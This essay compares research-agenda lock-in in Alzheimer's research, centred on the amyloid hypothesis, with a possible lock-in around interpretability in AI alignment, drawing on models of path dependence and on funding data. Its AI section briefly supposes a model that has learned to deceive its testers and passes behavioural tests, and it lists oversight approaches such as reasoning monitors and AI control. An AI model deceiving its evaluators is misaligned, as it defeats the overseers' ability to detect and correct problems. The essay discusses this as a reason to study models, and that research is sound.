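# Research Agenda Lock-In in AI Alignment and the Lessons of the Amyloid Hypothesis

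## The two research bets: amyloid in Alzheimer's disease and interpretability in AI alignment

Research agenda lock-in occurs when an agenda keeps a larger share of money and people than the evidence supports because past commitment makes it hard to leave. A research agenda is a line of work based on a shared guess about what will solve a problem, with its own methods and measures of progress. Some critics describe Alzheimer's disease research in roughly these terms. Since the early 1990s, much of that field has worked from the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that build-up of a protein fragment, amyloid-beta, starts the chain of events that causes the disease. Behl (2024), in *In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis*, argued that the field had let this one idea override a wealth of other data and theories for three decades, although almost every treatment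 aimed at amyloid had failed. Defenders of the hypothesis think it is basically right and the treatments came too late in the disease.

AI alignment, a younger field, studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. One of its best-known agendas is interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and the head of a leading AI company has publicly bet on it. Could alignment research get stuck on interpretability the way critics say Alzheimer's research got stuck on amyloid? Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of the two fields, so any parallel is an inference from the evidence on each side.

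### Plaques, tangles and the cascade

The German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described the disease's brain changes, plaques and tangles, in 1906. Plaques are deposits of the protein amyloid-beta between neurons. Tangles are clumps of another protein, tau, that form inside neurons; tau normally helps stabilise the tiny tubes that give a cell its structure. According to *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* (Karran and Hardy, 2014), pathologists have to find both plaques and tangles after death to confirm a diagnosis.

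Healthy brains make amyloid-beta too. Enzymes cut it out of a larger molecule, the amyloid precursor protein (APP), and the brain normally clears it away. The last cut can fall at different places, so the fragments differ in length. The longer ones, especially a form with 42 amino acids, stick together more readily than the common form with 40.

In *Amyloid deposition as the central event in the aetiology of Alzheimer's disease*, Hardy and Allsop (1991) proposed that amyloid deposits form first, then tau turns into tangles, and then neurons die. A year later, in *Alzheimer's disease*, a short article in *Science*, Hardy and Higgins (1992) named this idea the amyloid cascade hypothesis. They argued that the deposits cause everything else, including damage to blood vessels and finally dementia. They suggested that amyloid might lead to tangles by raising the level of calcium inside neurons,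 which would cause phosphate groups to attach to tau. The altered tau would then form the paired filaments that make up a tangle. They said they did not know how amyloid disturbed the calcium. They expected the whole process to take several decades.

The known APP mutations explained only a small proportion of cases. In a passage of the same article that critics still quote, Hardy and Higgins proposed that other causes, such as head injury, act by first triggering amyloid deposits. Boxers with dementia have both amyloid deposits and tangles, and amyloid appears as an acute response to injured neurons in people and animals, perhaps because stress signals switch on the APP gene. This response might pass, but in some people it might set off the full cascade.

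Behl wonders why the field never took up these remarks. If the brain makes amyloid in response to damage, then amyloid could be a by-product of the disease, or even a defence. That would be a reasonable conclusion, but Hardy and Higgins instead placed injury before amyloid in the causal chain and kept amyloid as the step through which every cause had to pass. Anyone who found a new risk factor could then place it earlier in the chain without giving up any part of the hypothesis. Schneider-Joseph, an AI safety engineer who spent six months reading the Alzheimer's literature and came away convinced of the hypothesis, does this with infection in *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis*. He may well be right about infection, but he could make the same argument even if the hypothesis were false.

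### The genetic evidence

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from genetics. An early clue was Down syndrome, in which a person has three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two. In 1984 George Glenner and Caine Wong, of the University of California, San Diego, discovered that the plaques in Down syndrome and Alzheimer's disease consist of the same protein. The APP gene turned out to be on chromosome 21, so people with Down syndrome carry an extra copy and make too much amyloid throughout life. According to Schneider-Joseph, two-thirds of them have Alzheimer's by age sixty.

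Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* tells how Carol Jennings, a schoolteacher in Nottingham, answered an appeal from John Hardy's laboratory in London for families with more than one case of the disease. Doctors had diagnosed her father and several of her aunts and uncles in their mid-fifties. In November 1990, Hardy's colleague Marie-Christine Chartier-Harlin found a mutation in the family's APP gene that leads to overproduction of amyloid. Only about 600 families in the world have this form of the disease. Hardy remembers the 1992 article as a simple extension of the finding, reasoning that if amyloid was the cause in this family, "maybe amyloid is the cause in all cases".

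Discoveries after 1992 fitted the amyloid hypothesis well. Mutations in two more genes, presenilin 1 and presenilin 2, also cause early inherited Alzheimer's, and presenilin proved to be the cutting part of gamma-secretase, the enzyme that makes the last cut in producing amyloid-beta. Selkoe and Hardy pointed out in *The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease at 25 years* (2016) that every dominant mutation known to cause the early-onset disease affects either this enzyme or the molecule it cuts. If the hypothesis were wrong, geneticists could easily have found an early-onset gene with no connection to amyloid.

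Selkoe and Hardy also describe some natural experiments that separate APP from its neighbours on the chromosome:

- Rare people with Down syndrome whose extra piece of chromosome 21 leaves out APP have the features of the syndrome but do not get Alzheimer's.
- Rare people with an extra copy of APP, but not of the rest of the chromosome, do not have Down syndrome and do get Alzheimer's, typically in their mid-fifties.
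- Carriers of an APP mutation known as A673T make less amyloid all their lives and have a lower risk of the disease.

Behl accepts that the family data are convincing, but he cites an alternative reading in which the mutation causes the disease and the disease then raises amyloid. *Three Dimensions of the Amyloid Hypothesis* (Musiek and Holtzman, 2015) discusses some mutations that are hard to reconcile with that order. These mutations do not change amyloid-beta production. They only make the fragment clump more easily or break down more slowly, and their carriers still fall ill.

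The argument is weaker when it extends from these families to everyone else. Behl puts inherited early-onset cases at under 5% of the total, and Schneider-Joseph puts them at about 1%. The practice of treating them as the same disease as ordinary dementia in old age began with a 1976 editorial by Robert Katzman, who relied largely on how similar the brains looked. Behl dates the narrowing of the field from that editorial. Schneider-Joseph thinks Katzman was right to combine them. In both forms, amyloid appears first, tau then spreads from the same region of the brain, and the tau misfolds into the same shape, out of at least eight that occur in human disease. The most common genetic risk factor in ordinary cases, the gene variant APOE4, also implicates amyloid. About 20–25% of people carry at least one copy, which raises the risk roughly fourfold and, in mice, slows the clearance of amyloid.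 But large genetic surveys have since linked dozens of other genes to the disease, many involved in immunity or the handling of fats.

Musiek and Holtzman also note that the family mutations bring the disease on earlier but hardly change how fast it progresses once symptoms begin. This suggests that amyloid starts the process and something else, probably tau, continues it. If so, the hypothesis could be right about the cause of the disease and still be a poor guide to treating people who are already ill.

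### Plaques without dementia

Some people die with many plaques in their brains but no dementia. Pathologists have known this since at least 1933, according to *Questions concerning the role of amyloid-β in the definition, aetiology and diagnosis*. The paper describes Sister Mary, a member of a long-running study of nuns, who scored high on cognitive tests at 101 even though her brain had abundant plaques and tangles.

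Systematic evidence was also available before 1992. *Clinico-pathologic studies in dementia* (1988) compared 28 elderly people's test results during life with their plaque and tangle counts after death. Nine had no dementia when doctors last assessed them, yet six of those nine had numerous plaques. Plaque counts distinguished poorly between people with and without dementia. Tangle counts did better, as everyone with numerous tangles in the cortex had dementia. The sample was small, and five of the six people with numerous plaques but no dementia had declined somewhat on their yearly tests, so they may have been in an early stage of the disease.

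Much larger studies of living people have since shown how common the pattern is. *Prevalence of Cerebral Amyloid Pathology in Persons Without Dementia* (Jansen, Ossenkoppele and Knol, 2015) pooled brain scans and spinal-fluid tests from 2,914 people with normal cognition. It estimated that 10% of such people have amyloid pathology at age 50 and 44% at age 90. *Prevalence of Alzheimer's disease pathology in the community* (Aarsland, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 23.5% of unimpaired Norwegians aged 70 or over have the brain changes of Alzheimer's. It used a blood test for a form of tau, which is only an indirect sign of plaques.

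Defenders of the hypothesis regard many of these people as future patients. Jansen and colleagues put the interval between the first signs of amyloid and the onset of dementia at 20 to 30 years, and Musiek and Holtzman cite follow-up studies in which healthy people with plaques were about four times as likely as others to develop dementia within two to seven years. These findings support the hypothesis by showing that plaques help predict dementia, though a by-product of some hidden earlier process could predict it too. The long delay also makes the hypothesis hard to test. If a drug clears the plaques and the patient gets no better, defenders can argue that the drug may have come too late, and this argument became important once trials began to fail.

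### Why look inside an AI model?

Chatbots and similar AI systems run on large neural networks. Developers train a network on vast amounts of text, adjusting its billions of numbers until its output is good, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The product works, but nobody can tell from the numbers why it gave a particular answer.

A model that had learned to deceive its testers could pass behavioural tests, the obvious way to check a model. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likens relying on such tests to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them (*The Urgency of Interpretability*, April 2025). If researchers could see the computation that produced an answer, they would have evidence that did not depend on the model's honesty. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that looks for those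 computations.

A natural first step is to examine what each artificial neuron, the basic unit of the network, responds to. This worked for some neurons in image models, such as those that detect cars or wheels, but most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated things. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition.

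A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a small additional network that researchers train to split the model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which, they hope, means something. Suppose the activity at one point in the model is a list of numbers, x. In the basic version, the autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one entry per feature, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

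f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training chooses W, V, b and c so as to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part grows when the rebuilt activity x̂ differs from the original. The second grows when many features are active at once, and the constant λ sets its weight. A good solution therefore describes each piece of text with a handful of active features out of many thousands or millions. The formula doesn't specify what any feature means, so people or another AI system have to look at the passages that activate a feature and decide what to call it.

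The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's models. When researchers artificially turned it up, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature affected what the model wrote. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in a mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If he is right, the researchers had found about 3% of the model's concepts, or less.

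### The bet on interpretability

Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming, within five to ten years, a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, a true "MRI for AI". Developers would scan a model for problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power, retrain it, and scan it again to see whether the retraining was working, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after prescribing a treatment.

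He was in a hurry because he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the scanner was ready. He urged rival companies to put more resources into interpretability, and academics and neuroscientists to take it up. He also admitted that a gap remained between finding features and making models safer. In the modest early test he cited, several teams found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

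The 2027 goal is now close and loosely worded. The essay does not list the problems that count or say what detection rate would be reliable, so people could disagree about whether Anthropic had met it. The goal is also a different kind of bet from the one on amyloid. The amyloid hypothesis is a claim about what causes a disease and may be false, whereas Amodei's claim that a method will become good enough in time could fail just because the method arrives late.

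Alignment researchers have several other lines of work to choose from:

- Training from feedback: people or other AI models rate a model's answers, and developers train it towards the ones that rate well.
- Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot check unaided, for instance by having one model criticise another's output.
- In behavioural evaluation and red-teaming, testers try to provoke dangerous or deceptive behaviour before users can.
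- Reasoning monitors read the steps that a model writes out on its way to an answer and flag suspicious ones.
- AI control starts from the assumption that a model may be untrustworthy, and limits the harm it could do through restricted access and constant checks.
- Theoretical work studies goals and agents mathematically, to find out what alignment would require of any system.

A researcher who spends five years on one idea can't spend them on another, but concentration can still make sense because a hard problem may need many people working on the same idea for a long time. Amyloid offered a molecule, a gene and a plan of action when its rivals were vague, partly because so few people had worked on them. According to Quanta Magazine, the decision to pursue it seemed rational. Interpretability has a similar appeal because researchers can count features and anyone can picture the finished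 tool. The people placing a large bet on one idea have to judge whether it is sound focus or a trap before they know how it turns out.

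## What lock-in is and how it arises without bad faith

The definition of lock-in contains three separate conditions, and an agenda has to meet all of them:

1. Its share of the field's money and people is larger than the evidence supports.
2. Past commitment to the agenda causes the excess.
3. Leaving is costly, even for people who doubt that the agenda will succeed.

The history of railway track shows that lock-in does not require anyone to be foolish or dishonest. Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence* that the British engineer George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and that he kept this width when he built railways for locomotives. Engineers have mostly favoured wider track, yet more than half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's gauge. A company that built a wider line could not have run its trains onto its neighbours'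 track.

Puffert's explanation, which he takes from the economist Paul David, is that the parts of a railway have to fit one another, each company gains when others use the same gauge, and the investment is hard to undo. Research plausibly works similarly. Datasets, measures of progress and reviewers' expertise develop around the same methods. A method gets easier to use as more people build tools for it, and a scientist who has spent ten years learning it can't recover that time.

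Some economists use a narrower definition. An article on FindLaw, a legal reference site, reserves the term for cases where a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would not cost much. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that if switching would cost more than it gained, staying is efficient and nobody has made an error. This objection is fair, but the cost to one person can differ greatly from the cost to the field. A biologist who gives up amyloid research while colleagues stay with it might lose a grant and a laboratory, while the field might lose very little if a third of its members moved together. Researchers can therefore have good personal reasons to stay in an agenda that the field would do better to shrink.

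### What lock-in is not

Near-unanimity can be justified. In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. By 1804 Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced the theory, as Kitcher (1990) describes in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. Chemists had good reason to agree on the new chemistry, and the speed of the change shows that they could abandon a theory nearly all of them had held.

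A field or an organisation can also deliberately concentrate on one approach. In 1962 NASA compared several ways of landing astronauts on the Moon and chose one, in which a small lander would separate from a larger craft in lunar orbit. NASA had a deadline and could not build every design, and its managers knew from the comparison what they were giving up. A focus like this becomes lock-in only if the reasons for it no longer hold and the organisation can't change course.

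Fraud can also draw people into a bad line of work, but it does so differently. Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, published fabricated results on tiny transistors, and other laboratories spent time and money trying to reproduce them. An investigation exposed him in 2002, and interest in his devices collapsed. People had followed what looked like good evidence, so they left once they knew it was false.

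Lock-in can also arise from bad luck. In the 1920s and 1930s most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's claim that the continents move. They had seemingly rigorous calculations that the necessary forces would be impossibly large, and Kitcher doesn't think they were unreasonable. Liebowitz and Margolis similarly distinguish a choice that looks wrong only in hindsight from an error that people could have recognised and avoided at the time.

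An agenda can start as a sound bet and become locked in later. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of FORTRAN, a 1950s programming language that programmers adopted for good engineering reasons and then found hard to abandon. The decision to pursue amyloid in 1992 may likewise have been right. Critics who allege lock-in need to identify a later time when the evidence changed and funding and researchers did not shift in response.

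### How a small lead becomes permanent

Arthur's paper contains the first version of a model that he published in 1989 and that economists still use to explain lock-in. Newcomers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the others, the S-types, naturally prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the values to an S-type are:

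value of A = a_S + s·n_A

value of B = b_S + s·n_B

Here a_S and b_S measure an S-type's own taste for A and B, with b_S larger, and s is the gain from each earlier adopter. An S-type chooses A despite preferring B when A's lead in adopters, n_A − n_B, exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s.

Suppose S-types value B over A by 6, before counting other adopters, and each adopter adds 0.5 to the value of the option they choose. The two options are then worth the same to an S-type when A is 6/0.5 = 12 adopters ahead. Once A is 13 ahead, S-types choose it too, so every later newcomer chooses A and its lead keeps growing.

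If R-types and S-types are equally common and arrive in random order, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings from tossing a coin. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short mathematical guide, treats the process as a random walk and shows that one side must eventually win. If the R-types' tastes mirror the S-types' and people follow their own taste in a tie, lock-in takes an average of 169 arrivals with the numbers above. A field that locked in after 169 arrivals would be split 91 to 78, which most observers would call balanced. A chance lead of six gives A a 73% probability of winning.

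Reversing the outcome gets harder with time. At a lead of 13, a subsidy slightly above 0.5 would bring S-types back to B. After another hundred newcomers have chosen A, the subsidy would have to exceed 50. Arthur concluded that small subsidies don't help an option that has lost, and that a large enough one may drive out the winner instead.

In research, the newcomers might be doctoral students choosing a topic. Each extra colleague brings software and advice, and is another potential reviewer who understands the work. A student who thinks another agenda is more promising could still reasonably join the popular one for these benefits. They help the student, but may have little to do with whether the agenda will cure a disease or make an AI system safe.

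In Arthur's simplified model, adopters can't wait, choose only once, and ignore what others may do later, but real researchers do change fields. The basic model also explains only why one option persists. That option need not be worse for the field, since the R-types get what they wanted.

For that, Arthur needed a variant in which everyone has the same tastes but B improves faster with use. Puffert reproduces the payoffs, some of which are:

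| Earlier adopters of that option | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first person compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The next person does the same, because B still has no users and so is still worth 4. No one ever adopts B, although after 90 adopters it would have been worth far more than A. A research agenda that needs years of groundwork before it produces anything could lose to a quicker one in the same way.

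Liebowitz and Margolis reply that people who could see these numbers would act on them. The owner of B, for example, could sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. Puffert answers that people seldom have the numbers when they choose. This seems right for research, where nobody knows the value of a neglected approach. Nobody owns a research agenda either, so a funder would have to take the owner's place and pay for the unprofitable early years on a guess.

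The two sides also disagree about the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) used its history to introduce the idea that chance events long ago can still shape an economic outcome. In David's account, as Puffert summarises it, typing schools happened to teach touch-typing first on QWERTY machines, so offices bought those machines and more typists learned the layout. David cited experiments showing that the rival Dvorak keyboard was much faster. Liebowitz and Margolis found those experiments dubious, and the ergonomic studies they cited gave Dvorak an advantage of 2–6% at most. QWERTY may have won by accident and still be nearly as good as its rival. Similarly, a historian could show that early commitment explains amyloid's dominance without showing that any other approach would have produced a better drug.

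### How much of a field should one agenda have?

The evidence condition is the hardest to check because nobody can look up the right share. Giving everything to the agenda most likely to succeed would be a mistake. Kitcher imagines chemists who want the structure of a very important molecule and can either use X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays and, Kitcher writes, "are still working on the problem".

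The trouble is that the hundredth person on a method usually adds less than the first person on another one. Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra short, that both methods could not work. An adapted example lets them succeed or fail independently. There are 100 researchers, and the probabilities of success with n people on A or m people on B are:

P(A) = 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20))

P(B) = 0.3(1 − e^(−m/20))

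Method A can't do better than 0.6, and method B can't do better than 0.3, however many people work on them. The number 20 determines how quickly each method approaches its limit.

| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.596 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.589 | 0.190 | 0.667 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.570 | 0.259 | 0.682 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.551 | 0.275 | 0.674 |

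Moving 40 people away from A lowers its chance of success by less than three percentage points and raises the field's overall chance from about 0.60 to 0.68. The best split is close to 62/38. An agenda with 95% of the people in this field would have too many, even though everyone correctly believes it is the best one.

But the answer depends heavily on how fast returns fall. With 200 in place of 20 in both formulas, returns fall more slowly, and all 100 people should work on A. A defender of a dominant agenda can therefore make a respectable case by showing that additional researchers still add a lot. Someone who thinks interpretability has too many people and someone who thinks it has too few may agree about its chance of success but disagree about what the next hundred people would achieve.

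Kitcher thought ambition might lead researchers to spread themselves across methods without being told to. Suppose 100 chemists each want a prize, and everyone working on a successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all 100 work on method A, which then has a 0.596 chance of success, each has about a 0.006 chance of the prize. The first person to switch to method B is much less likely to solve the problem than the whole A group, but wouldn't have to share the credit, and so has about a 0.015 chance. More people switch until 72 are on A and 28 are on B, when nobody gains by switching. The field's chance of success is then 0.678, which is almost the best possible and higher than Kitcher's high-minded chemists achieve.

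For this to work, the researcher has to be able to pursue B until the results come in. Most scientists need a grant and a job first, and they get these from people who judge their plans. If the members of a review panel sincerely believe that A is the better method and rank each proposal by its own promise, the A proposals will come out on top every time. The panel is making the same choice as the high-minded chemists, but it is choosing for everyone else, so B will get nothing.

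Even a milder preference can be enough. In the example, the lone entrant's prospects on B are about two and a half times those of someone on A, but this advantage disappears if a proposal on B is less than about 41% as likely to be funded as one on A. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues along these lines that the spread of effort depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand.

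Kitcher found another way for a field to get stuck, which doesn't involve reviewers. Some methods achieve little until a critical mass of people are working on them. Suppose the limits are still 0.6 and 0.3, but progress starts slowly, speeds up, and reaches its limit at 30 people. On Kitcher's formula for such cases, someone who switches to B alone now expects about 0.001, compared with 0.006 for staying on A. Nobody will switch first, even though everyone agrees that the field would be better off if 30 people switched.

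But if eight people moved together, each would expect about 0.0066 and would do better by moving than by staying. Kitcher suggested that hierarchy may make a field more flexible than it would be if everyone chose alone, because a laboratory head can take a whole team along.

### Agreeing too early

In Kitcher's model everyone knows how good the methods are. A model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, published in two versions in 2007 and 2010, looks at researchers who have to find this out. Rosenstock, O’Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the earlier version with the example of doctors choosing between an old drug and a new one:

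- Everyone knows that the old drug works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, but the doctors don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse.
- In each round, each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better and records how many patients recover.
- Doctors then see the results of the colleagues they are in contact with, and use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, to update their beliefs.

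Only people who prescribe the new drug produce evidence about it. If its early results are bad by chance and everyone hears about them, everyone may go back to the old drug, and nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman compared groups in which everyone shared results with everyone else and groups arranged in a ring, in which each person heard from only two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong. In the ring, a few people usually kept trying the new drug long enough to discover it was better. Zollman concluded that a field needs transient diversity, a period of disagreement that lasts long enough to test the options properly and then ends.

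Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations with other numbers and found that the advantage of poor communication mattered only when researchers were few, gathered little data at a time, and faced options that were almost equally good. Zollman had set the new drug's success rate at 50.1%, against 50% for the old one. In groups of six, raising it to 51% shrank the ring's advantage to about two percentage points, and at 53% the advantage vanished. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, fully connected groups reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and rings always did, but the connected groups took 20 rounds on average and the rings took 1,977.

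So Zollman's model gives no general reason to keep scientists from hearing about one another's work. Rosenstock and colleagues accept that a period of disagreement helps, but think a better way to get it is to have people test options that currently look worse. The simulations in *Better than Best* also favour some variety, since groups whose members adopted any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. Some questions in alignment may fall within the narrow range of conditions where Zollman's result holds, with few researchers and small, noisy differences between methods, but that is only a guess.

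Zollman's historical example has also been questioned. Most stomach ulcers come from a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, which Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified in the 1980s. In the usual story, scientists had dropped the bacterial theory because of one influential study. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people, using a stain unsuitable for finding these bacteria, and reported that there were none in the stomach.

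For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained some form of the word "acid". The sample leaves out work in other languages, but it is strong evidence that most researchers had lost interest in a bacterial cause before Palmer published.

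Radomski and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Early bacterial studies had blamed the wrong microbes, and other laboratories could not repeat them. Treatments aimed at acid seemed to work, including an operation to cut the nerve that controls its release. Doctors had also become interested in stress, especially after ulcers spread among soldiers in the Second World War. This account makes the ulcer case look more like lock-in than the old one did, because it involves treatments that seemed to work and the medical practice built around them, instead of a single misleading paper. The case is also a warning about using history in this kind of argument, because philosophers repeated the Palmer story for years before anyone counted the papers.

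### Predicting new facts or explaining away failures

These models describe how people crowd into an agenda, but an outsider can't use them to judge whether the agenda still deserves its place. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge this around 1970. In his view, every serious research programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up. When an experiment goes against them, they change something else, such as an assumption about the instruments or the conditions. Lakatos had no objection to this. He called a programme progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain failures after the event.

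Twice in the nineteenth century, a planet strayed from its calculated path, and astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They were right about Uranus, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted position. For Mercury, they proposed a planet called Vulcan and looked for it for decades, but it didn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

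The history of the amyloid hypothesis includes examples of both. The discovery that presenilin mutations act on the enzyme that produces amyloid was a success like Neptune, because supporters had not built the hypothesis around those genes. The claim that treatments fail because they come too late becomes a real prediction if supporters name a stage of the disease at which clearing amyloid will help and then test it. If they name an earlier stage after each failure, the claim begins to look like Vulcan.

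Interpretability is a set of methods, so Lakatos's distinction needs some adapting. A reasonable version would have researchers predict what their tools will find in a model, preferably something that methods that take less effort would miss, and then check. An explanation they fit to the model's behaviour afterwards would count for much less.

Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme. Such a programme can recover, and he accepted that people may rationally stay with one as long as they admit the risk. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic, objected that scientists can't use a standard with no deadline to decide when to quit. They can always ask for a few more years, and they are sometimes right to do so.

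## How concentrated the money is in each field

Estimates of amyloid's share of Alzheimer's research range from under 14% to 90%. They differ in whether they count dollars or projects, public money or all money, and studies that mention amyloid or drugs that attack it. Without a rough figure, nobody can judge whether an agenda's share is too large. Alignment funding is harder to measure because the AI companies, which probably spend the most on it, don't publish a breakdown of their spending.

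### Amyloid's share, from 14% to 90%

The highest figure comes from Raymond Tesi, who runs INmune Bio, a company developing an anti-inflammatory drug for Alzheimer's. In 2019 he told a reporter that 90% of the money spent on Alzheimer's research and drug development in 2015 went to work based on removing or reducing amyloid. His figure included spending by industry, private foundations and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

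The NIH was spending about $1.6 billion in 2022 on projects that mention amyloid, or about half of its Alzheimer's funding, according to *Blots on a field?* (Piller, 2022), a journalist's investigation of suspected image tampering in amyloid research.

The Alzheimer's Association gave the lowest figure in 2025. It reported in *Contrary to Clear, Verifiable Facts, Secretary Kennedy Continues to Repeat Harmful Myths* that amyloid was the therapeutic target in less than 14% of new NIH Alzheimer's projects from 2014 to 2023. The Association was responding to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had told Congress that Alzheimer's research had followed one hypothesis for 20 years and shut out all others.

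Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, instead counted drug trials in phase 2, which looks for early signs that a treatment works, and phase 3, the large final tests before a company applies for approval. Of the 497 trials he could classify, 153 targeted amyloid. So did 11 of the 12 trials he lists as the largest.

| What is counted | What qualifies as amyloid work | Amyloid's share |
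|---|---|---|
| All spending, 2015 (Tesi) | Anything that relies on removing or reducing amyloid | 90% |
| NIH Alzheimer's money, 2022 (Piller) | Projects that mention amyloid | About 50% |
| New NIH projects, 2014–2023 (Alzheimer's Association) | Projects with amyloid as the therapeutic target | Under 14% |
| Phase 2 and 3 trials, 2010–2026 (Guth) | Trials with amyloid as the main target | 31% |
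| The 12 largest trials on Guth's list | The same | 92% |

The two NIH figures can both be right. For example, researchers in an NIH-funded study of sleep in old age might scan their volunteers for amyloid plaques. The project would count towards Piller's half because it mentions amyloid, but not towards the Association's 14%, because it doesn't test a treatment aimed at amyloid.

Piller's article also gives a much smaller figure, the $287 million that the NIH spent in 2021 on studies labelled "amyloid, oligomer, and Alzheimer's" (oligomers are small, soluble clumps of amyloid). Congress earmarked $3.1 billion for Alzheimer's research that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Curing Alzheimer's by Investing in Aging Research*, so studies with this narrower label received about 9% of the money.

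The Association counted projects rather than dollars, so its figure would understate amyloid's share of the money if amyloid projects tended to be larger. The count also starts in 2014, so it covers only half of the 20 years Kennedy was talking about and none of the 1990s and 2000s, when critics think the field narrowed.

Guth's 31% also depends on which trials are counted. His total of 497 includes 93 trials of drugs that act on the brain's chemical messengers, a class that includes the older treatments for symptoms. Without those trials, amyloid's share rises to 38%. Only 23 trials targeted tau.

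Each figure also suits the interests of its source. Tesi had spent years trying to raise money for a rival approach. Piller was writing about possible fraud in amyloid research, which matters more if amyloid is half the field. The Association lobbies for NIH dementia funding and was defending that funding against a minister who had called the agency corrupt. Guth has argued elsewhere that amyloid may protect the brain, though he also reports that 321 of the trials he counted had nothing to do with amyloid or tau, which weakens the usual complaint against the field.

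Tesi's figure of 90% is the hardest to believe. Companies spent about $42.5 billion on testing Alzheimer's drugs in people between 1995 and mid-2021, or about $1.6 billion a year, according to *The costs of developing treatments for Alzheimer's disease*, a study funded by the drug company Biogen. The NIH spent $631 million in 2015. Even if all the private money had gone to amyloid, about 65% of the NIH's money would have had to go there too for the total to reach 90%. Piller found a smaller share using a very loose definition, and some private money certainly went elsewhere. But 90% is close to Guth's figure for the largest trials, and an executive seeking backing from a large drug company would have had those trials in mind.

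### Why the most expensive bets were the least varied

Phase 3 trials took 57% of the private spending, or about $24 billion, so a few very large trials can give one target a much bigger share of the money than of the trials. If each of Guth's 12 largest trials cost 20 times as much as each of the other 485, amyloid would have 31% of the trials but 50% of the money. The multiple of 20 is hypothetical, but any large multiple would have a similar effect.

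Most of this money never passed through the NIH. Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, counted 413 Alzheimer's trials registered from 2002 to 2012. Industry alone paid for 322 of them and the NIH alone for 28. Hodes (2024), in *Alzheimer's and Related Dementias Research Update*, told advisers to the NIH director that the agency had supported some of the basic science behind the two newest amyloid drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, but had not funded their trials. So the NIH could have had a varied portfolio even while nearly all of the field's most expensive trials had the same target.

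The figure of 11 in 12 comes from Guth's table, which covers only terminated trials. It therefore leaves out two completed trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide, which enrolled 3,808 people between them, and the trials that led to the approval of lecanemab and donanemab. Some of the 11 were also extensions, in which people from an earlier trial continued on the same drug, so they were not separate decisions to test an amyloid drug. The 11 still include six different amyloid drugs. The twelfth trial, which tested the diabetes drug pioglitazone, was the largest in the table, with 3,494 people.

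Guth gives three reasons why companies were least adventurous when they had the most to lose. He thinks regulators made amyloid the easier route to approval, believers in amyloid dominated review panels, and executives feared their shareholders. Executives who stop a billion-dollar programme have to explain the waste to investors, but if they carry on and it fails, they can blame the biology.

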